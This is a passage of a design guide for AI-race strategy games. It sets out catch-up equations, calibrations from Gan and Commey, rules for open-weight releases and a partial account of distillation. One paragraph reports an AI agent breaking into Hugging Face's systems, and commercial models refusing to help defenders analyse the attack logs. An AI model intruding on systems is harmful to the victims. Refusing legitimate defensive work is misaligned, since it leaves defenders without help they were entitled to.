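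A developer estimated that even an advanced country would get 60% or more of its technologies at least partly through spread. Most technologies unlock options, but the country still has to pay for them. An AI game can work the same way. A follower that learns how the leader trained a model still needs the computing power to train its own.

A simplified version for two AI developers would be

follower's monthly gain = r + a × s while it is behind, and r once it is level

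where s is the most that can spread in a month and a, between 0 and 1, is the follower's capacity to absorb it. For an AI developer, a would stand for computing power and skilled staff.

In this version, the gap doesn't settle at a steady size above zero. If s is 1 point a month, the follower needs a = 0.8 to match a leader that gains 2. At 0.7 it falls behind by a tenth of a point every month. At 0.9 it gains a tenth of a point every month until it draws level, and then stays level. A designer who wants a follower to trail by about six months throughout the game would have to set a to exactly the right value, and the gap would still change if either side's speed changed.

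Empire, a multiplayer strategy game, has a similar rule. Empserver's *Concept : Technology* describes an option that gives each country a bonus equal to half the average progress of the countries currently producing technology. If the leader is the only other country producing technology and gains 2 points, the follower gets 1. If the leader pauses, the bonus disappears at once, even if the follower still has plenty left to copy. That would be right only for a follower that had already copied everything within its reach.

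### Closing a share of the gap

The last family makes diffusion proportional to the distance. Nelson and Phelps proposed it as their second model, and thought it somewhat more realistic than the fixed delay. With L for the frontier and F for the technology in use,

dF/dt = δ(L − F)

where dF/dt is the speed at which F rises. Users who are far behind have a lot to take up and improve quickly. As they get closer, less remains and they slow down.

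Nelson and Phelps assumed that the frontier grows by a constant percentage each year. The technology in use eventually grows at the same rate but never catches up. The gap, as a proportion of the technology in use, settles at the frontier's growth rate divided by δ. If the frontier grows 10% a year and users close 20% of the gap each year, the frontier settles at 50% above the technology in use. Better education raises δ and narrows the gap but has no lasting effect on growth. If the frontier stops growing, the gap shrinks towards zero.

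Their frontier isn't a rival. It is the technology that everyone would use if adoption were instant, and it advances whatever the users do. The users invent nothing themselves. For a game, the designer has to replace the frontier with a leader who makes choices and give the follower some research of its own. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, made both changes when they applied the model to countries, with the United States as the leader. In points per month, the result is

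follower's monthly gain = r + δG

This is the only one of the four families that keeps each rival's own research separate from diffusion, settles at a steady gap, and responds sensibly when the leader changes speed.

### Gan's follower equation

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a version of this rule, built for a race between two AI powers, to study how long an agreement to pause AI development could last. The model's rule for the follower is about the most complete catch-up rule a game designer could borrow.

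Capability runs from 0 to 1. At 0, an AI can automate machine-learning engineering, a milestone called the Automated Coder. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower slightly below. In the notation used above, the follower's speed is

dF/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F)/φ(0) + δ · max(L − F, 0)

Everything before the plus sign is own research, and everything after it is diffusion.

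| Part of the equation | What it represents | Value in Gan's calibration |
|---|---|---|
| a | The follower's own research speed at the start, if it were at the Automated Coder level | 0.0016 a month |
| e^(γt) | Growth in its research capacity | Doubles every 12 months |
| φ(F)/φ(0) | How much its own AI speeds up its research | 0.87 at the start, rising to 10 at capability 1 |
| δ | Share of the gap that diffusion closes each month | 10.6% |
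| max(L − F, 0) | The capability gap, or zero if the follower is ahead | 0.058 at the start |

Computing power doubles every six months in the model, but research capacity grows more slowly because Gan assumes that a developer needs four times the computing power to do research twice as fast. The follower's own AI matters because better models help build the next ones.

The "max" in the last part of Gan's equation stops diffusion once the follower takes the lead, so the old leader receives nothing from the new one. If the lead can change hands, the game should apply δ to whichever player is behind.

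At the start, diffusion adds 0.1063 × 0.0585, or about 0.0062 a month, and the follower's own research adds 0.0014. Diffusion therefore supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, which is probably the figure from the paper that designers will most want to quote. The 81% follows from two judgements rather than a measurement. Gan chose a and δ so that the follower would start six months behind and need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. Both targets come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which judged that the United States led China by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

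The estimated share from diffusion is also sensitive to its assumptions. With constant speeds and the same 12-month catch-up time, Gan finds that a four-month lead would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead 58%.

In the calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Under Gan's assumption about computing power, that speed corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's computing power, which a designer can check against the players' resource sheets. Giving the Chinese player a fifth of the American player's chips contradicts the calibration if both players use their chips equally well.

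### A worked example with constant speeds

A tabletop game can usually drop the growth terms and hold each player's research speed constant within a turn. The leader gains g = 2 points a month, the follower gains r = 1.2 from its own research, and δ = 0.1.

Each month the leader widens the gap by 2 points, the follower's research narrows it by 1.2, and diffusion narrows it by a tenth of whatever it is. The gap stops changing when these balance:

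steady gap = (g − r)/δ = (2 − 1.2)/0.1 = 8 points

Since the leader gains 2 points a month, an 8-point gap is a calendar lag of four months. The follower now also gains 2 points a month, of which 0.8, or 40%, comes from diffusion.

Suppose that the leader stops. In the first instant the follower is still moving at 2 points a month, but diffusion fades as the gap closes, and by the time it draws level only its own 1.2 points a month remain. The catch-up time is

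T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/r) = 10 × ln(1.667) ≈ 5.1 months

where ln is the natural logarithm. The fixed delay would have given four months. With no diffusion at all after the stop, the follower would need 8/1.2, or 6.7 months.

If the leader slows down instead of stopping, the outcome depends on whether it still moves faster than the follower's own research. At 1.5 points a month, the steady gap falls to 3 points and the follower never overtakes. At 1 point a month, the formula gives a steady gap of −2, which means that the follower goes past, in this case after about 16 months. More generally, the gap after t months is

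G(t) = G\* + (G₀ − G\*) e^(−δt)

where G₀ is the gap at the start and G\* is the steady gap. The formula holds until the follower draws level. It also shows how fast a gap drifts: with δ = 0.1, half the distance to the steady gap disappears about every seven months.

This drift can mislead players. If the game opens with a gap of 16 points and the rule has a steady gap of 8, the rule alone will shrink the lead to 12 points within seven months, and players may credit whatever policy they tried that turn. The starting gap should equal the steady gap unless the designer wants the lead to erode.

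The formulas also show that better security helps the leader much more when it comes early. If the leader cuts diffusion by 10%, from 0.1 to 0.09, on the day it stops, the follower's catch-up time rises by only about 0.1 months. If the leader had made the same cut long before, the gap would have widened to 8.9 points, and the catch-up time would be about 0.6 months longer.

### One lag fits many rules

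A designer can't read the catch-up rule from the measured lag, because different mixtures of a follower's own research and diffusion can produce the same lag. In the next table, the leader gains 2 points a month, and all three followers trail it by 8 points, or four months.

| Own research, r | Diffusion rate, δ | Catch-up time if the leader stops | Gap a year after diffusion is cut off | Gap a year after the leader doubles its speed |
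|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 points a month | 0.05 | 4.5 months | 12.8 points | 26 points |
| 1.2 points a month | 0.1 | 5.1 months | 17.6 points | 22 points |
| 0.4 points a month | 0.2 | 8.0 months | 27.2 points | 17 points |

These followers look identical until something changes. The most dependent follower is the slowest to catch a leader that has stopped, and it falls furthest behind when diffusion ends. But it keeps up best when the leader accelerates, because the wider gap gives it more to copy. The last column assumes that the follower's own research doesn't also speed up.

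Gan finds a similar spread of catch-up times in the full model when the lag stays at six months but the follower's progress shifts from diffusion to its own research. The computing power column in this table uses Gan's assumption that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed.

| Initial progress from diffusion | Own research speed relative to the leader's | Computing power relative to the leader's | Time to catch a halted leader |
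|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 months |
| None | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 months |

The last follower has the same computing power as the leader and wouldn't stay six months behind for long. The other four start out at the same speed. The designer who gave out a fifth of the leader's chips should therefore expect a catch-up time closer to seven or eight months than to twelve.

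One more fact is needed to choose among these rules, and the easiest to discuss is p, the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. If the gap is steady and the lag is ℓ months, the rest follows:

r = (1 − p)g, δ = p/ℓ, T = (ℓ/p) ln(1/(1 − p))

For China and the United States, the middle starting value was a gap of 7 points, a lag of six months at 14 points a year. That gives these settings:

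| Share from diffusion, p | Own research, r | Diffusion rate, δ | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.93 points a month | 3.3% a month | 6.7 months |
| 50% | 0.58 points a month | 8.3% a month | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 0.23 points a month | 13.3% a month | 12.1 months |

The last row roughly reproduces the AI Futures Project's judgement. That row's diffusion rate is higher than Gan's 10.6% because Gan's leader has been accelerating, and the follower starts at the slower speed the leader had six months earlier. Nobody has measured p directly, so a designer who uses one row should rerun the game with another.

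### When the follower is too far behind

Closing a share of the gap also has a weakness, because the help grows with the gap and has no limit. With δ = 0.1, a player 100 points behind gains 10 points a month from diffusion alone, five times the leader's speed. A small state that far behind would improve faster than any other player, even with no data centres.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested an alternative in which diffusion weakens when the follower is very far behind, perhaps because it can't use such advanced technology. Followers then catch up fastest when the gap is moderate, and a country whose capacity is too low never catches up. Their data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured this version. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep pace with American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind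 over the next 35 years. Schooling and national productivity are very different from computing power and AI models, so the result supports having a limit but gives little guidance on where to set it.

Their formula uses the ratio of the follower's level to the leader's, which means nothing on a scale with an arbitrary zero such as the ECI. A designer can instead choose a distance M at which nothing useful gets through, and replace δG with

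δG(1 − G/M), or zero if G is greater than M

With M = 40 points and the other numbers from the worked example, the steady gap rises from 8 to about 11 points. A follower more than about 29 points behind now keeps falling back unless it builds up its own research or the leader slows down. With M = 20, diffusion never reaches the 0.8 points a month that this follower needs to keep pace, so it falls further behind whatever the starting gap. The choice of M can determine whether a follower stays competitive, so the designer should test it before the session.

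### Dice, coins and lookup tables

A spreadsheet can apply the catch-up rule month by month, but a facilitator running a live game needs a version that takes only a few seconds. Most mistakes happen when converting a monthly rate to a longer turn.

If nothing else changes the gap, diffusion closes a share 1 − e^(−δn) of it over a turn of n months. At a monthly rate of δ = 0.1, this is 26% in three months, 45% in six months, 70% in a year and 91% in two years. Multiplying δ by n instead roughly works for short turns, but over a two-year round like those in Intelligence Rising it would close 240% of the gap and put the follower far ahead of the leader.

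The order of steps also matters. In a six-month turn, the leader's research adds 4.8 points more than the follower's. If the facilitator closes 45% of the gap before adding the research, the steady gap is 10.6 points instead of 8. If the research comes first, the steady gap is 5.8. Adding half of the research before the diffusion step and half after it gives 8.2, which is close enough to 8.

A lookup table avoids both problems, because the designer does the calculation in advance with the formula for G(t). This one covers a six-month turn with r = 1.2 and δ = 0.1:

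| Gap at the start of the turn | Leader stops | Leader gains 2 a month | Leader gains 4 a month | Leader gains 2 a month, no diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Follower leads by 4 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| 8 points | Follower leads by 1 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
| 12 points | 1 | 10 | 19 | 17 |
| 16 points | 3 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| 20 points | 6 | 15 | 24 | 25 |

The facilitator finds the row for the current gap and the column for the leader's action, and reads off the new gap. If the follower catches up during the turn, the entry includes what the follower's own research adds afterwards.

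A dice roll is a good way to decide catch-up when players should be unsure how long a lead will last. Empire uses one for countries that are far behind. It sets a floor at one fifth of the leading country's technology level, and each turn a country below the floor has a 20% chance of closing a third of its distance to the floor. On average, that is one fifteenth of the distance per turn. Countries above the floor get no help, so the rule doesn't affect competition among the leaders.

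For followers nearer the front, an ordinary die can give the right average for a six-month turn at δ = 0.1. The follower closes none of the gap on a 1, a quarter of it on a 2, half on a 3, 4 or 5, and all of it on a 6, for an average of 46%. But a follower who rolls once a turn has a 52% chance of at least one 6 in four turns, so a single session would be very little evidence of how long leads last.

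In games with a technology tree, the facilitator can toss a coin every six months for each technology that the leader has and the follower lacks. The follower receives one technology per head, earliest first, so that it never gets one without its prerequisites. This closes half the gap on average, very near the 47% that Gan's diffusion rate implies for six months. The result also varies much less than it would with a single roll for the whole gap. With eight technologies missing, the follower gets between two and six of them 93% of the time. The follower's own research continues separately under the game's usual rules.

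### Two hours or two days

A two-hour game has time for perhaps three or four turns, and players won't learn a formula. If they can't pause, change speed or cut off diffusion, a fixed delay announced by the facilitator is enough. RAND's scripted exercises are close to this case. If any player can pause, a fixed delay is a poor choice because it overstates how much a player loses by pausing. A printed lookup table avoids this problem and takes no longer to use.

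In a two-day game, players have time to learn how the rule works and plan around it, so the follower needs its own research score, which lets investment and chip purchases affect its progress, and a diffusion rate δ that players can raise or lower. The designer should split δ by channel, since a leader that stops publishing hasn't stopped theft. A spreadsheet can calculate this in monthly steps even if players act only every three or six months. If the players include states or companies with very different resources, the rule also needs a limit on absorption, either a multiplier on δ like the one in *Victoria 3* or a distance M beyond which nothing diffuses.

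The discount rule suits fewer games, those with many developers of similar strength who spend most of their turns buying technologies. It works badly with two rivals because the price can only be full or half. If secret projects matter, the rule also needs a way to hide prices.

Whatever the game's length, the designer can test the catch-up rule in about ten minutes before the first session. The designer runs the rule without players for the full game, then again with the leader stopped halfway, and a third time with diffusion switched off halfway. If the gap grows out of control, vanishes or goes negative in a way the designer can't explain to a sceptical player, the rule's numbers need changing.

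## Setting the rules for publication and open-weight releases

A game that sets a separate diffusion rate for each channel can begin with the two that players open by choice, publishing research and releasing a model's weights. Both reach every other player at once, and the publisher can't take either back. They need different rules because released weights give rivals a finished model, while a paper helps them build one.

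### What a paper and a set of weights pass on

After reading about a method in a paper, a developer still has to write the code, find the data and computing power, and repeat enough of the experiments to make the method work. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that this takes time and effort, so whoever has an idea first can have a brief monopoly on it even after publishing it.

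DeepSeek's R1 matched several results of OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after its release, although OpenAI had not published its training method. This one case suggests that a well-equipped rival with a full description of a similar advance should need no more than that long to catch up. Three months is a reasonable delay to set for a close rival, and a developer with less computing power should need longer.

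Open weights give the receiver a working model as soon as it has the hardware to run it. The receiver can also fine-tune the model by training it further on its own data. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training data and code, which developers often withhold. A follower can therefore use a model that it couldn't have made.

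A rival can still do a lot with an open-weight model. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 and described the training it had done without mentioning where the model came from. *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026) reports that within a day a developer found a label in Cursor's software traffic that identified the underlying model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Chinese laboratories had earlier benefited in the same way from an American model, Meta's Llama. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many of them first built on Llama's weights and architecture.

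Downloading a model doesn't provide everything needed to train the next one. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) describes a market for training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. The leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and the companies following them buy the same ones later at a steep discount. A follower that downloads a strong model still has to wait for that discount or make its own environments.

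A game can represent all this by giving each developer two scores. The use score is the capability of the best model the player can run, and it determines what the player can do in the world. The build score is the capability of the best model the player could train, and the catch-up rule applies to this score. Suppose a follower has a build score of 145 and gains 0.6 points a month from its own research. Another developer then releases the weights of a 157-point model. The follower's use score jumps to 157, but its build score stays at 145. Without help from other channels, the follower needs 20 months to build a model that good, and by then a frontier moving at 14 points a year has risen another 23 points. If the game used only one score, the download would have saved the follower those 20 months of research.

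Running a stronger model may also speed up the follower's own research. The designer can represent this with a small research bonus, as long as the bonus is much smaller than the jump in the use score.

### How soon the weights arrive

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares the timing of five releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, 264 days after announcing it. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out on the day they were announced. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own servers and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July 2026.

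Commey acknowledges that five hand-picked cases can't show how common each pattern is, but a rule should be able to reproduce those cases. In a game with six-month turns, weights should normally arrive in the same turn the player announces the model. A delay of one or two turns should happen when a player chooses it, as OpenAI did when it held GPT-2 back and released it in stages, or when a regulator imposes it.

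Even after a model's weights are published, some players can't use it right away. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for running Kimi K3. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. A hospital with one good server could have used gpt-oss immediately but might have to wait up to a year for a much smaller model as good as Kimi K3. Commey suggests recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and the day a particular actor gets it working. A player's use score should change on the last of these dates.

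### Whom withholding delays

Developers often justify keeping a model's weights private by saying that it gains time. Commey models whom this delays, using a laboratory that must decide whether to release a model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through intermediaries or downloading a comparable foreign model. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, may have fewer of these options, and opportunistic attackers have almost none.

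Each actor finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of having a substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, as illustrations rather than estimates. Adversaries then wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute, and defenders wait 1.43. After one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. An immediate release would have raised both to 100%, so withholding reduces the defender's chance of having the capability more than the adversary's. For an opportunistic attacker, λ is close to zero, so withholding works for as long as the laboratory continues it.

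The rates for different routes add together, so another developer's release shortens the delay even if the laboratory's own security hasn't changed. Suppose an adversary's combined rate from theft, distillation and its own research is 0.45 a year, for an average wait of 2.2 years. If foreign developers release adequate models at a rate of 0.5 a year, the total rises to 0.95 and the average wait falls to 1.05 years.

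Release is not always the better choice, because the ranking of policies depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured. In Commey's baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it, with safeguards, 1.72 years later. Publishing immediately with safeguards does almost as well. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of settings within each of three sets of ranges. Permanent hosted access was best in 8% of combinations with the narrowest ranges and 32% with the widest.

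A head start for defenders only helps if they use it quickly enough. If they put protection in place at a rate μ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they finish before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline values, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and a fast adversary (λ = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise that. A facilitator can use these two results as the odds for a well-organised and a badly organised early-access programme.

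Hosted access can also fail defenders when they need it. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most open models. Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused to handle real attack code. They finished the analysis on their own copy of GLM-5.2. A single incident can't show how often this happens, but a game about cyberattacks could let hosted models refuse a defender's requests, with a downloaded model as the fallback.

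### A date instead of a constant rate

Two of Commey's assumptions don't suit a strategy game. The first is that adversaries find substitutes at a constant rate, so one that has waited two years is no closer to a substitute than on the first day. Open models instead approach the frontier along a trend that players can see. The second is that each actor finds its substitute independently, whereas an open release becomes available to everyone on the same day.

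A simpler rule is that withholding delays a rival only until the next-best open model arrives. If C is the capability of the withheld model, O is the capability of the best open model from any other developer, and v is the speed at which other developers' open models improve,

withholding delay = (C − O)/v, or zero if O is at least C

The table uses a speed of 14 points a year and assumes that the rival has no quicker route.

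| Developer that withholds its weights | Its model, C | Best open model from others, O | Delay | Rival's use score in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed leader | 164 | 157 | 6 months | 157 |
| Strongest open developer | 157 | 154 | 2.6 months | 154, rising to 157 |
| Second open developer | 154 | 157 | None | 157 |

For the closed leader, the rival's use score also rises over the six months, from 157 to 164. When the strongest open developer holds back, its rivals lose at most three points of capability, for less than three months (last two columns). A rule that left them with nothing during that time would greatly overstate the effect of withholding.

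O should be a score for the capability at stake. In a game about cyberattacks, it should be the highest cyber score of any open model, even if another open model is stronger overall. A rival that can build or steal an equivalent sooner should have it as soon as it does so, and a rival with little hardware should get the model later than the formula gives.

The formula also assumes that other developers keep improving and releasing their models. If they had been building on the withheld model's predecessors, as Chinese laboratories once built on Llama, v should fall when those releases stop. If every strong open developer stops releasing, the formula gives no date, and rivals have only their own research and the channels that don't need the publisher's consent.

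### Why players publish or hold back

No player would release a model if doing so only helped rivals, so the game has to reward the publisher. Real developers release models for several reasons.

One reason to release open weights is to attract customers. Meta argued for Llama by pointing out that businesses want to customise a model, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. According to 王, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in time, so it shut both models down worldwide for 18 days. 王 links the fear of such shutdowns to decisions by Cursor, Thomson Reuters and the legal AI company Harvey to build on Chinese open models. The shutdown can't explain Cursor's decision, which came three months earlier,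 but it gives later customers a good reason to want a copy that nobody can switch off.

A release can also bring in money directly. 吕 (2026) reports in *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* that the Kimi K3 licence requires a company selling access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once the company's revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Moonshot's share can reach 30%. If a model becomes the standard that others build on, its developer can also sell hosting, support or chips for it.

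Publishing papers helps mainly with recruitment and prestige. Bostrom observes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations, and that the most talented young researchers have the most to gain. In a game that tracks talent, a player who stops publishing could lose a unit of talent after a few turns.

A follower may also give its model away to undercut the leader, which can narrow the gap even if the follower learns nothing from the leader. In August 2026 OpenAI planned to cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models by 80% and 20%, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, attributes this to Chinese competition. 吕 attributes the general fall in closed models' prices mainly to a price war among OpenAI, Google and other large companies, so open models probably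 explain only part of it. Even a partial effect matters, because the leader pays for its next model out of revenue and investment. In the earlier worked example with constant speeds, slowing the leader by a twentieth reduces the steady gap from 8 points to 7.

A company that withholds its weights, on the other hand, keeps subscription income, data from users and control over what they do with the model. Commey notes that these motives exist whether or not withholding makes anyone safer. A company may also release too much if the harm from misuse falls on others. The leader usually has the most income to lose, so in the game it will tend to withhold while followers release. Open weights will then mostly help players who are further behind and do little to close the gap between the leader and its nearest rival.

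### Bostrom's argument about openness

Bostrom considers what happens if developers promptly publish their source code, algorithms and ideas. Everyone then has the same methods, and the remaining differences come from computing power and data. More developers stay near the front, so the leader may be unable to pause without losing its lead. Bostrom gives the example of safety work that takes six months and can't begin until the rest of the system works. A leader in a close race would also struggle to adopt a safety measure that made its AI slower. The main benefit of prompt publication is that a small group becomes less likely to monopolise advanced AI.

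The catch-up rule makes the argument about pausing easy to check. In the same worked example, where δ is 0.1, the catch-up time is 5.1 months, slightly too short for Bostrom's six months of safety work. With δ = 0.085, the leader has just enough time to finish. If openness doubled δ to 0.2, the leader would have only 2.6 months. Whether a careful leader has time for the work therefore depends on a difference in δ so small that a designer might round it away.

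Bostrom thinks that openness has smaller drawbacks when advanced AI is still far away, because the information would have spread before it arrives anyway. A project could therefore start open and close later. The rule supports this, since if the leader halves δ from 0.2 to 0.1, the gap grows from 4 points to 7.6 within two years, close to its new steady value of 8. But one attraction of openness is the guarantee that a developer will share the benefits of advanced AI, and a policy the developer can reverse doesn't provide that. A game could offer a binding promise to publish as a separate action that other players can bargain for.

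In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) responded to an early version of the argument by asking which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that many people fear concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands. Bostrom also distinguishes between kinds of openness, and regards sharing safety techniques as clearly good if it doesn't reveal too much else. A game can easily represent this distinction by having a safety paper lower every player's accident risk without adding to their build scores.

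Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and advocate of open models, argues in a statement quoted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that proprietary systems that filter most of what people read pose a larger near-term danger than any misuse of open ones. Even if he is right, Bostrom could also be right about pausing, since a society may prefer a closer race to a monopoly. Commey's objection bears more directly on secrecy, because it gives a case in which secrecy holds back defenders longer than the adversaries it targets. But Commey's model doesn't include a race, so it can't show whether a leader would have time to pause.

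Bostrom was writing about code and ideas, before the release of large models' weights became a major issue. His argument applies most directly to papers, which raise a rival's build score. Releasing weights without the training method has less effect on who builds the most advanced AI first.

### What companies release now

Bostrom wrote in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the source code. Companies have since become more guarded about their strongest models. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method. Cases like this show the direction of the change but not its size. Counting papers wouldn't measure it either, because a company can publish hundreds while withholding the most important one.

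The share of δ that comes from publication is therefore an assumption, and a designer should try more than one value. If publication accounts for 0.02 of a total δ of 0.1, an 8-point gap grows to 8.8 points six months after the leader stops publishing, and eventually to 10. If publication accounts for none of δ, stopping has no effect. In both cases, secrecy gains the leader little within one turn.

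Companies have gone back and forth on releasing model weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 and became the best-known advocate of open models, then moved towards closed ones after a lukewarm response to Llama 4 in 2025. In August 2026 it released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. Elon Musk's xAI has released the weights of older models while keeping its newest closed. A game can represent this by letting players release last year's model without losing much of their advantage.

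Chinese developers were still releasing their strongest models in the summer of 2026. On 13 August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first open-weight model in its top "Max" line, and DeepSeek launched the final version of V4 Pro. In July, Shen (2026) had reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts expected tighter rules as these models approached the frontier. In August, Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases had continued despite years of such predictions. President Xi Jinping had called for both openness and "controllability" in the same speech, and Webster concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance them.

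Two developments since then could slow open-weight releases. In October China proposed export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets them as showing that Beijing can stop the releases, not that it has decided to. On 3 December DeepSeek published its conditions for releasing weights, which TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises. The company compares each new model with the strongest open model and with the frontier on each type of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

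| DeepSeek's model in a given risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|
| Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard safety checks |
| At least as strong as the best open model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| At or above the frontier | Committee approval and documented evidence of a safety margin |

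DeepSeek tests each candidate without the filters that protect its hosted service, because those filters aren't included in the download. It decides separately whether to host a model and whether to release its weights, so its best model could remain available only through its own servers, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out. The policy sets no numerical limits, and its strictness hasn't been tested. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee's members come from the company's own departments, with outside experts invited when necessary.

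Like the withholding rule, the comparison with other open models gives DeepSeek the most freedom to release when its weights would add least to what is already available. If Moonshot releases a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model that needed committee approval the day before may need only the standard checks. A game can reproduce this by requiring approval only for the first open release at each new capability level. The player representing Beijing should have a separate veto over any Chinese release.

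### Two sample action cards

The first card covers a method that added 2 points to the publisher's build score. The delays and point values on both cards are judgement calls that a designer can adjust.

| Publish a method | Effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Gives up a lead of as much as 2 points; gains a unit of talent | Next turn |
| Close rival with ample computing power | Build score rises by up to 2 points | 3 months |
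| Developer with much less computing power | Build score rises by up to 1 point | 9 months |
| Player that doesn't train models | None | None |

A rival that has already discovered the method gains nothing from the paper. The facilitator should also exclude these 2 points from the gap when applying the ordinary diffusion rate. Otherwise, the rival will receive part of the same advance twice.

The second card releases the weights of a model with capability S.

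| Release open weights | Effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Loses exclusive income from the model; gains customers for its other services; can't recall the weights | Same turn, unless the publisher delays release or needs approval |
| Weaker player with a data centre | Use score rises to S; build score doesn't change | Under 1 month |
| Player with one server or an ordinary computer | Use score rises to S when a small enough model exists | Up to 12 months |
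| Defender | As for other players with the same hardware, but protection counts only once it is in place | About 5 months more |
| Opportunistic attacker | Use score rises to S, and the attacker can remove the safeguards | Under 1 month with rented hardware, otherwise up to 12 |
| Stronger closed developer | Scores don't change; loses some income | Next turn |

The five months for defenders come from Commey's illustrative deployment rate. Before applying the second card, the facilitator checks the best open model already in play. If that model is at S or above, nobody's use score changes, and the publisher can gain only customers.

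## Setting the rules for distillation, hiring and theft

A leader that publishes nothing and keeps its weights private still can't stop diffusion completely. Rivals can collect its model's answers, study its products, hire its staff or break into its systems. If the game gives each of these channels its own rule, the leader can decide which ones are worth the resources needed to close them.

The middle settings for China and the United States make a convenient test case. The leader gains 1.17 points a month, and the follower trails by 7 points, or six months. Half of the follower's progress, 0.58 points a month, comes from its own research, and the other half comes from diffusion at a rate δ of 8.3%.

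### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a developer first collects the kinds of problems its own model should handle, such as programming or mathematics problems. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, including the working if the teacher shows it. It filters out bad answers, perhaps by running the code or having another model grade the text. Then it trains its own model, the student, on what is left.

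During training, the student reads a question and the start of the teacher's saved answer, then gives a probability to every word that could come next. The penalty for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher wrote. The penalty is 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.7 when p is 50%. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the total penalty, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

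AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early case. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

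Distillation is cheaper than discovery because the teacher's developer has already paid for the failed experiments. A model that learns by trial and error also produces many wrong answers, while a student trains mostly on answers left after the wrong ones were filtered out. Distillation requires only a modest amount of text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones with about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It also estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

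The method only works with access to a stronger model, and the student usually ends up somewhat below it. DeepSeek's students show this clearly. They started as versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the sizes below count the parameters each model uses for a single token:

| Model | Size | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
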